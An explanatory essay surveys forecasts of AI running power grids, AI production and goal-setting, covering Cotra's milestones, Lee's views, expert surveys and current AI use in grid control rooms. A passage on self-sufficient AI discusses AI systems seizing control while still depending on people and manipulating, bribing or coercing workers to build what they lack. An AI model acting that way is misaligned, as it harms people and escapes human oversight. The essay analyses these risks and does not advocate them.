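# How plausible are forecasts that AI will take over infrastructure, production and goal-setting?

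## What would it mean for AI to take over infrastructure, production or goal-setting?

Artificial intelligence already does some of the work of running power grids, warehouses, factories and offices. Some forecasters expect AI systems to run the physical economy with little or no human help within about ten years, others think fifty years is more likely, and a few doubt it will ever happen. Infrastructure here means the systems that other activity depends on, such as electricity and freight. Production means making physical goods, including computer chips and robots. Goal-setting means choosing an organisation's aims, rather than working out how to achieve aims that somebody has already set.

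A forecast that AI will take over infrastructure, production or goal-setting needs a milestone, meaning a point at which AI does a stated share of some work, defined precisely enough for someone to date it and check it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, argues in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The best-known milestone, "artificial general intelligence", is too loosely defined to date or check. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and by January 2026 commentators were already arguing over whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had met that definition. Cotra thought it had not, partly because the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

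### Capability, deployment, control and authority

People often confuse what a system can do, what someone has installed it to do, what it controls from moment to moment, and what it is authorized to decide. In an electricity grid, for example, software already sets the output of nearly every power station, but a person still has the authority to overrule it.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the Texas grid with a dispatch program that sends each generator a new target output every five minutes. The program looks for the cheapest mix of generation that will meet expected demand without overloading the power lines (ESIG, *ERCOT Regulation Service*). It is a conventional optimisation program, not a learning system of the kind people now usually call AI, but the same questions arise for both.

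A person supervises the program. Under ERCOT's (2025) control room procedures, the operator at the real-time desk checks that the program has reached a solution and that the solution is reasonable. The operator can manually adjust the total generation the program calls for and phone instructions to the companies that run the power stations. The procedures also give the operator "clear decision-making authority", which includes cutting off customers' power to save the grid without asking anyone more senior.

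The program's capability is finding a workable, cheap set of outputs for a whole grid in minutes. Its deployment is ERCOT's use of it every five minutes on the real grid. In an ordinary interval the program also has operational control, meaning it makes the moment-to-moment decisions that determine what the system does. The operator keeps formal authority, the legal or organisational right to decide, override or dismiss, but may go a whole shift without using much of it.

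Control can stay with the software even when a person steps in. If the program fails to start on schedule, ERCOT (2026) tells the operator to start it by hand about every five minutes until someone fixes the fault. The program still sets the power stations' outputs during that time. The operator dispatches the stations directly only when the program itself breaks down or its results cannot hold the grid steady.

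Arrangements between people and machines differ in when the person acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic United States, works this way. In *EMS*, Shah (2024) found that the program takes about a minute and a half to solve each case, a dispatcher spends two to two and a half minutes reviewing the result, and approval takes about three seconds. Generators are then under instruction to follow the new signals, according to the rule reproduced in *Desired Dispatch Operations* (Baizman, 2023).

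Nobody could redo the calculation for a region's electricity supply in the two minutes available for review, so the dispatcher checks whether the answer is plausible. PJM (2019) said this check relies largely on experience, with dispatchers looking for unusually high or low values, generation moving the wrong way, and odd prices that may come from bad input data.

The check does catch problems. Shah (2024), in *Education*, describes the case of a solar farm that is producing 50 megawatts while its owner's paperwork still lists a maximum of 100. More output from the farm would relieve an overloaded power line nearby, so the program that PJM deployed orders the farm up to 100 megawatts and treats the problem as solved. The extra 50 megawatts never arrive, and the line stays overloaded. The program cannot do the job alone with stale data, so a dispatcher has to call on a different power station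 by hand.

Texas is closer to the second arrangement, supervision with a power to intervene, because the program acts unless the operator objects. This suits work that moves too fast for a person to approve each action. For example, a separate PJM program called automatic generation control calculates every two seconds how far the grid has drifted out of balance and signals power stations to correct it.

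Under full autonomy, nobody approves an action or stands ready to stop it. The two-second program is not fully autonomous, because dispatchers watch its results and can take over. Utilities can more easily accept full autonomy where mistakes do little harm. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) would let AI write customers' outage messages unsupervised. But they would have a person supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker, a switch that can disconnect a high-voltage line. For riskier uses, they recommend starting with AI that only makes recommendations, then automating particular functions after a successful trial (for example, one in which 99% of its recommendations were correct), and always keeping a manual override.

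Stewart and colleagues also warn that as AI takes over tasks, people may lose the skill and the feel for the system that they would need to do those tasks themselves, or to notice that the AI is about to do something dangerous. An operator who had lost these abilities would still have the formal authority to override the AI, but could do little with it.

This is a problem for attempts to put autonomy on a single scale. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes an index running from 0 to 1, the average of four scores: how independently a system decides, how independently it acts, how well it adapts in real time, and how far it can modify itself. Nogay sensibly keeps this apart from a second measure, of how deeply the system is embedded in energy, data and physical equipment, because a trading program can be highly autonomous and still move nothing but money. But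 the score for independent decisions is the share of decisions that go through without a human override. A grid whose operator seldom needs to intervene would score the same as one whose operator no longer knows how. The index measures control and is silent on authority. (Nogay's own scores, such as 0.65 for smart grids, are illustrations, not measurements.)

Goal-setting is a further step. The dispatch program in Texas chooses outputs, but people chose its aim, which is the lowest cost within safe limits. Means and ends are not always this easy to separate. In dry, windy weather, the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric sometimes cuts power on purpose because a damaged line could start a wildfire. To automate this decision, a utility would have to specify in advance how large a power cut a given fire risk justifies. The software would still be pursuing people's aim if they set that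 threshold, but if it came to set the threshold itself, it would have begun to choose the utility's goals, or at least which of them gives way when they conflict.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

None of this measures how much an industry still needs its people. To gauge that, Cotra imagines stopping every human from working in a sector and asks how far output would fall.

If people stopped working, farm output would fall by 100% and everybody would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. Tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously since then, but they still need people to drive, load and mend them. If people kept working without the machines, Cotra guesses that yields would drop by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 190% because most of the output depends on both people and machines, so it is counted in both losses.

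Each loss is a percentage of *Y*, the amount people and machines produce together. If the machines could produce *M* alone and the people could produce *P* alone, the loss from removing the people is 1 − *M*/*Y* and the loss from removing the machines is 1 − *P*/*Y*. The two losses sum to 100% only when *M* + *P* = *Y*, as they would if people and machines worked separate fields and never helped each other. On a real farm they depend on each other, so removing either one loses most of the harvest. We therefore can't tell from how much machines have added to output how much they could produce without people.

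Cotra names three points on the way from total dependence on people to none. A sector reaches adequacy once its machines could produce anything at all with every human removed, though output would still collapse.

Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people. In the notation above, *M* has overtaken *P*, where *P* now stands for people who keep their ordinary tools and lose only the AI. Suppose a sector produces 100 units with both, 60 with AI alone and 40 with people alone. It has passed parity, but removing the people would still reduce its output by 40%. Cotra expects that people will still be better than AI at many important subtasks when a sector first reaches parity. A milestone she proposed earlier, the "full automation" of AI research, required that firing a leading AI company's whole technical staff would slow its progress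 by less than 25%. She places that milestone somewhat beyond parity.

Supremacy is the first point at which a sector's productivity would rise if people were removed, so that *M* exceeds *Y*. Chess has already reached this point. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move, but the person adds nothing to the play and costs money.

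The definitions are clear enough to argue with, but it is hard to observe when they have been met. Nobody would hand a whole sector to machines that could barely run it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra makes the same point about AI research. In 2026 she guessed that AI agents left to do the research alone would get stuck within weeks, but she could not rule out that tens of thousands of them, writing mostly bad code for years, would eventually make slow progress.

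A forecast of adequacy should also specify the length of time it covers. Cotra holds that removing people would always have reduced every major sector's output to zero. That is too strong if taken literally, since an unattended solar farm would keep generating power for some time, but it works over a period long enough for equipment to wear out and break.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra expects two domains, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for the others. AI production is carried out by what one can call the AI production stack, which is everything needed to make and run AI, including mines, chip factories and the firms that equip them, power plants, data centres and the transport between them. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee for *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, objected that chips and power are difficult to separate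 from the rest of the economy, because each depends on ores, parts and haulage that depend on other things in turn.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes that forecasters stop arguing about general intelligence and ask when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough machinery, energy and materials to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if all humans died. This is the most demanding milestone in the debate, and it covers the whole stack at once. It is stricter than bare adequacy, because a stack that made one working chip a year would be producing something, but its data centres would wear out much faster than it could replace them.

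In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out what such a population of AIs would have to do. To avoid powering down, it would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace its power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, it could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making its own code more efficient, but those savings would run out. It would then have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch them into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build housing and power sources for the chips. As growth used up the easily obtained supplies, it would have to find new materials and new energy, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require new science well beyond what humans know. Lee adds that it would also require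 tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but nobody has written down.

An AI could be clever enough to do all this and still not meet Cotra's test. Coinlive reported that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar-sounding test of whether an AI, loaded into a robot body after all humans had vanished, could carry on civilisation by itself. Cotra's test requires AI to be running the robots, mines and factories already, whereas Buterin's assumes only that the AI is given a body. If people were still building and maintaining the power plants when they all died, an AI that knew how to do that work might not get robots to the plants before the electricity failed, though Cotra allows that it might find a way round the problem.

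She counts this dependence on deployment as a strength of the definition, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows. Someone who expects the technology to go unused for decades will give a much later date, so the milestone exposes that disagreement. The milestone will be less helpful in the murky period she expects just before the threshold, when robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs throughout the stack, and nobody is sure how replaceable those remaining people are. For that period she suggests weaker milestones, such as how many people a given AI population needs, and whether they must be experts or could be unskilled workers following an AI's instructions through an earpiece.

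These milestones matter for catastrophic risk because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But Cotra points out that AI systems might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, or might manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked. This would be harder the more people they needed. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, far too many to coerce quietly, whereas a few hundred might be threatened or bribed. Workers whom AI systems cannot do without can also refuse to work, but they lose that leverage as the systems come to need them less, even if no AI ever seizes power. Some writers call this process gradual disempowerment.

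## Who has forecast these milestones, and what dates do they give?

Few forecasters have estimated when AI will run power grids, freight or chip factories. Most forecast when AI will be able to do office work or AI research, so dates for the physical economy have to be extrapolated from those estimates. Cotra and Lee are exceptions, as both have forecast when AI will be self-sufficient, which means running the whole AI production stack. Their central estimates are at least forty years apart.

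In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten, or by early 2036. Interviewed alongside Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, or by about 2046. His median was 50 years, or about 2076, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Cotra's date depends on companies automating the physical stack and the software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and if a supplier lags, they can try to take over its work.

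Lee allows 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with a person's full physical abilities, which he thinks nobody has built yet, and a world with 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He reasons from machines he has reported on, such as Starship's wheeled delivery robots, which carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. When he went to see them six years before the interview, they worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why.

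Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots rather than software, since Lee has said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. But Cotra also sees a route to self-sufficiency that needs no humanoid robots. AI far cleverer than people might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to justify a very low probability for this, while Lee expects this technology could take decades to develop.

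Each of them named evidence that would change their mind. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She also wants someone to map the whole stack and track how many people it needs each year, which would let others check her forecast long before 2036.

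### From AI research to AI production

Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026) sets out six milestones: adequacy, parity and supremacy for AI research, and the same three for AI production. For research, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, or roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She expects supremacy so soon after parity because at parity the field would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, gives her parity date as early 2030.

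For production, Cotra describes a sequence of steps but gives no timetable. The AI systems that came out of the research stage would need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining ore and making semiconductors. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

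She gave rough timings for a similar sequence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She thought that by the early 2030s AI would probably outdo the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer. It might then take AI another year or two to control enough equipment to gather raw materials, run the chip factories and do the repairs, though she was very uncertain about this physical step. Elicit suggests "perhaps 2032" for automating the whole production pipeline, but does not attribute the date to anyone.

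Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, seems to fall between the forecast of a year or two for this step and Lee's forecast of decades. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. A third-party summary of that post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, lists his median dates as early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for "AI Stack + Conflict Parity", apparently parity in both the production stack and warfare. The research date matches the one Elicit gives for Greenblatt. If the summary is right, he expects the physical stack to follow research by three to four years.

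Forecasters had revised some of these dates by the end of the year. In early November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called these findings the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

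Cotra worked back from that doubling to the effect on individual researchers. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. The two multiply, so the growth rate of computing power, *c*, and that of methods, *s*, add. If *c* stays the same and the total *c* + *s* doubles, *s* has to rise to *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its original value. She estimated this multiple at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

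Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, making methods improve 2 to 3 times faster through labour alone takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Cotra raised this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

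The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI is responsible for all of the speed-up, and *c*/*s* takes the values that give Cotra's 2.5 to 3, that range corresponds to about 2 to 25 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas running out. METR also redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

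Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. After METR's report, all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously forecast a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

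Others also revised their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, including those of many sceptics. It includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year.

METR's report is evidence about research, though. It supports an earlier date for automated mines and chip factories only if the physical step follows quickly, as Cotra expects. Lee could accept every number in the report and still think that most of the 50 years he forecast will be needed.

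### The expert panel

A much larger group has been giving dates since June 2025 in a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When it began, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

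Two of the panel's early questions relate to infrastructure. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public's median forecast was 12%. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

Neither of these is a forecast of AI taking over a sector. The electricity question is about how much power AI will use, and AI could use 7% of the supply without controlling any of the grid. The ride-hailing question is closer, since software would do the driving. But it excludes freight, and the owner of a driverless fleet may still need people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

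The experts on the panel disagreed widely, but mostly within their own professions. Across 408 comparisons between the professional groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The answers don't support the assumption, which people often make, that economists are the sceptics on such questions and AI company employees the enthusiasts.

The panel's best-known number is 23%, for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The organisers first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. They corrected that description in November 2025, after a reader pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest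 match to reality.

The average expert therefore expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves about half for the moderate scenario. These are predicted vote shares, so an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" could give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would, although the two hold very different views of the future.

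*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports new forecasts that the panel made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. This time, the question defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

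The experts' median estimates are an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which puts the even-odds date between 2050 and 2065.

The definition also leaves out physical work. So the panel's median date for AI that can do office jobs is more than a decade later than Cotra's date for AI that can do those jobs and also run the mines, factories and power stations. In some ways the panel disagrees with Cotra more than Lee does, because Lee thinks AI could plausibly do the cognitive part within ten years.

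In the same survey, experts and superforecasters both predicted a larger impact from AI by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. They rated it on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The survey closed about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so these answers may also be out of date.

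Some heads of technology companies forecast much earlier dates than the panel does. In August 2025, when a social media user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was "about right". Few other forecasts from company leaders cover physical work so explicitly, but Musk replied in one line and gave no argument.

### An older survey of researchers

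In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question about every *occupation* produced a 50% date of 2116.

The dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Researchers answered the occupation question after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Whatever the reason for the gap, neither date can be taken as what researchers really believe.

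Forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' surveys, some respondents estimate how likely a milestone is by a given year, while others estimate the year by which it reaches a given probability. The first group's answers have tended to imply later dates.

Governments sometimes avoid giving dates for these milestones. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disrupts the workforce and one in which it disappoints. The table below leaves them out because they were planning aids without probabilities.

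| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026, in Planned Obsolescence | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | Judgement that companies will automate software and physical work in parallel |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | Slow spread of delivery robots and driverless cars |
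| Cotra, April 2026, in Planned Obsolescence | AI research adequacy, parity and supremacy | Within a couple of years, a couple more, then within another year | Judgement about current AI agents, then a research feedback loop |
| Cotra, April 2026, in Planned Obsolescence | AI production adequacy, parity and supremacy | After the research milestones, no interval in the text | AI that learns quickly, plus enough robots |
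| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | AI runs chip factories, repairs and supply of raw materials | Perhaps 1–2 years after AI beats top experts at remote work, itself probably early 2030s | Recent progress in robotics |
| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | Faster progress on large software tasks |
| Greenblatt, via *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines* | Parity in the AI stack and in conflict | Median late 2034 | Second-hand figure |
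| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's estimates for Anthropic |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Autonomous vehicles make 20% of US ride-hailing trips | End of 2030 | Median of expert answers |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI uses 7% of US electricity | 2030 | Median of expert answers |
| Expert panel, 2026, in Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Median of expert answers |
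| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Combined survey answers |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Combined survey answers |

### How far to trust the dates

Most rows in the table forecast different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. People can also mean different things by "AGI", even when they have been given a definition. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel discussion in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panelists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight of the ten also said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have said both. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much weaker idea of AGI and said we more or less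 have it already.

These forecasts are also opinions, and forecasters have revised them quickly. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median date of 2050 for AGI. In January 2026 she forecast a harder milestone about fifteen years earlier than that date.

She has been too cautious over short periods as well. METR measures AI by its "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In mid-January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours at 50% success, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought her forecast much too conservative. (METR's margin of error on that 12 ran from 5 hours to 66.)

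In the expert panel's spring survey, the median expert expected the best model's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model already at 3.1 hours.

Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on software benchmarks, but that doesn't mean they are underestimating its progress in factories, or even in ordinary office work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that METR's tasks are clearly specified software problems, probably the thing AI does best. The human completion times used for comparison also come from people new to the code, and someone who worked with it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time.

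Wiblin's point about reliability matters more here. By METR's rule of thumb, a model that succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of a given length always completes about a third of those tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts can get the middle third done. But a power grid or chip factory with no people would need someone or something to do the tasks the AI never completes, and a rising time horizon is little help in predicting when no such tasks will be left.

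Data from inside AI companies also fall well short of the benchmark trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times longer than either company's figure. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. This is a serious problem for forecasts that take a date for automated research directly from the METR graph, but less so for those that start from METR's separate estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving.

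More argument may not bring the dates closer together, because each side can already explain why the other is wrong. Cotra observes that people who expect slow change start from about 150 years of roughly 2% annual growth in the richest economies, which continued through electricity, television and computers, and they see every prediction of a sudden break as the same mistake repeated. People who expect fast change start from the much longer record, in which growth has sped up, and they think each proposed bottleneck might slow AI down without stopping it. The evidence that could change either side's view is mostly about particular industries, such as how much of a grid operator's work software can already do and what happens when it fails.

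## Could AI run an electricity system without people?

Software already makes most of the second-by-second decisions on a large electricity grid. People plan maintenance, handle emergencies and restart the system after a blackout, and AI is beginning to help them with some of this. People also do nearly all repairs, which look much harder to automate than control-room work.

### The layers of control

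Protective relays make the fastest decisions. They measure the current and voltage on a line, and when lightning or a falling tree causes a short circuit, they trigger a circuit breaker that usually disconnects the line within about a tenth of a second. No person could react in time, and engineers were installing relays long before digital computers existed. Machine learning may help with faults that ordinary relays miss, such as a broken line lying on dry ground, which can draw too little current to trip a breaker. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a report by protection engineers, lists detecting such faults with neural networks as an emerging application.

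Automatic controls keep the grid's frequency steady. Alternating current in North America runs at 60 cycles per second, and this frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. If a large power station fails, governors on the other stations' turbines respond within seconds by letting in more steam or water. Programs like PJM's automatic generation control then bring the frequency back to normal over the next few minutes. If the frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers without anyone's approval.

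Dispatch programs like the one in Texas reset the power stations' outputs every few minutes. Grid operators also run software that simulates possible failures. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) does this for much of the western United States as "reliability coordinator", overseeing the networks of many utilities. According to CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026), a presentation to those utilities, each run simulates more than 10,000 possible failures. In each month of 2025, an average of between one and four of these simulations produced no solution.

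Utilities automated all of this without modern AI. People do the slower work, which starts months ahead, when utilities ask to take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance. Somebody has to check that these outages won't be dangerous in combination.

In an emergency, people also have to judge whether the software is right. CAISO's presentation described procedures, due to take effect in February 2026, for when its tools indicate that the grid may be insecure. Staff have 15 minutes to show that the result is wrong. If they can't, they begin corrective measures, short of cutting off customers. If they still can't after 30 minutes, they declare the grid insecure.

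Restarting a grid takes longer still. On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and restoring them took until early the next morning. After a collapse like this, engineers start the few power stations that can start without outside power, build small islands of working grid around them, match the islands' frequencies and join them together. If equipment has failed, a crew has to inspect it on site.

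### What AI does in control rooms now

CAISO uses AI agents to help with outage planning. Khuhro describes the system in detail in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, but is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO. The figures come from a CAISO employee's presentation on a 2026 conference panel.

CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the AI agents go through more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anything odd. One agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and another monitors critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the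 final decision.

The agents therefore take about one second per request, while the analysts' 40 hours work out to about three and a half minutes per request. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because people still have to read its results and make the decisions. Khuhro doesn't say how many of the 40 hours the system saves or how often it is wrong.

The most important measure would be the number of dangerous outages the agents fail to flag. When the audience asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people as a backup. That is reasonable, but reviewers who come to rely on the flags will be less likely to catch a problem the agents miss.

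CAISO's February 2026 presentation doesn't mention the agents. The energy news site Latitude Media reported that in July 2025 CAISO's staff were still testing four agents one at a time, because AI systems can hallucinate, and hoped to integrate them by December. If Khuhro's account is right, the agents went from separate tests to nightly use within about a year.

China Daily (2025) describes a similar tool in China, a virtual dispatcher called Qihang that detects faults, makes phone calls and drafts work orders at the state utility's Jiaxing branch. Hours after a typhoon hit the region in July 2025, a human dispatcher used it to deal with a tripped line. The utility reported that dispatchers spent 30% less time finding information during a pilot.

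American research has also concentrated on AI that advises operators. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed an assistant that would read procedures, suggest actions and test them on a simulated copy of the grid before an operator decided. In a much more modest preliminary test, they had a small language model match equipment names between the real-time operations and planning databases.

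Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is closer to a working assistant. Its language-model agents choose and run established engineering programs, then explain the results in plain language. One agent uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and check which equipment might fail. The laboratory reported consistently correct results on standard grid models, but data from a live grid is messier, and out-of-date readings can cause errors.

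The US government is paying for more of this work through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced 26 challenges for it in February. One aims to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%, according to Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the money also goes to tools that support operators in real time.

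The largest project budget in these announcements is small by industry standards. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million effort to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Its main purpose is to help utilities plan for new sources of demand.

A pilot in Xinchang, a county in eastern China, comes closer to AI acting by itself. On June 12, 2026, solar panels there were producing so much that power flowed backwards through the local network. According to Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), an AI agent "instantly responded" by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing how five local lines operated. The agent had learned through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error with rewards for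 good results.

Xinhua, the state news agency, doesn't say whether a dispatcher approved these commands. The lines ran at 10 and 35 kilovolts, far below the voltages used for long-distance transmission, so a mistake would probably have affected only part of a county. Dialogue Earth, citing state media, reported that some Chinese provinces also use AI to dispatch power from batteries at data centres. These batteries belong to "virtual power plants", groups of small power sources and customers with adjustable electricity use that an operator controls together.

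The French grid operator RTE has run competitions since 2019 in which AI agents control a simulated network. These provide useful evidence of capability, but an agent can restart the simulation after causing a blackout. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied AI in grid operation from 2022 to 2024 and emphasised using it to help operators who face too much data.

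### Why people keep the final decision

No general rule stops American utilities from using AI. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of it in the electricity sector, and they expect standards to fall behind adoption. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA has published principles for AI in industrial control systems, but they are only guidance. Wills summarises them for plant owners in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*.

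The existing rules, however, are written for human grid operators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the reliability standards, requires people in real-time operating jobs to hold its certificate. In an emergency, an AI could search NERC's standards, which Choi and colleagues put at 1,926 pages, much faster than a person could. But under these rules a utility can't replace its certified operators with software, however good the software gets.

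Another NERC standard, CIP-004, requires background checks and training for people with access to critical control systems. Some people in the industry have suggested treating AI agents as if they had met these requirements. A critic on the industry site Energy Central argues that NERC should never allow this, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a problem won't return in a slightly different form.

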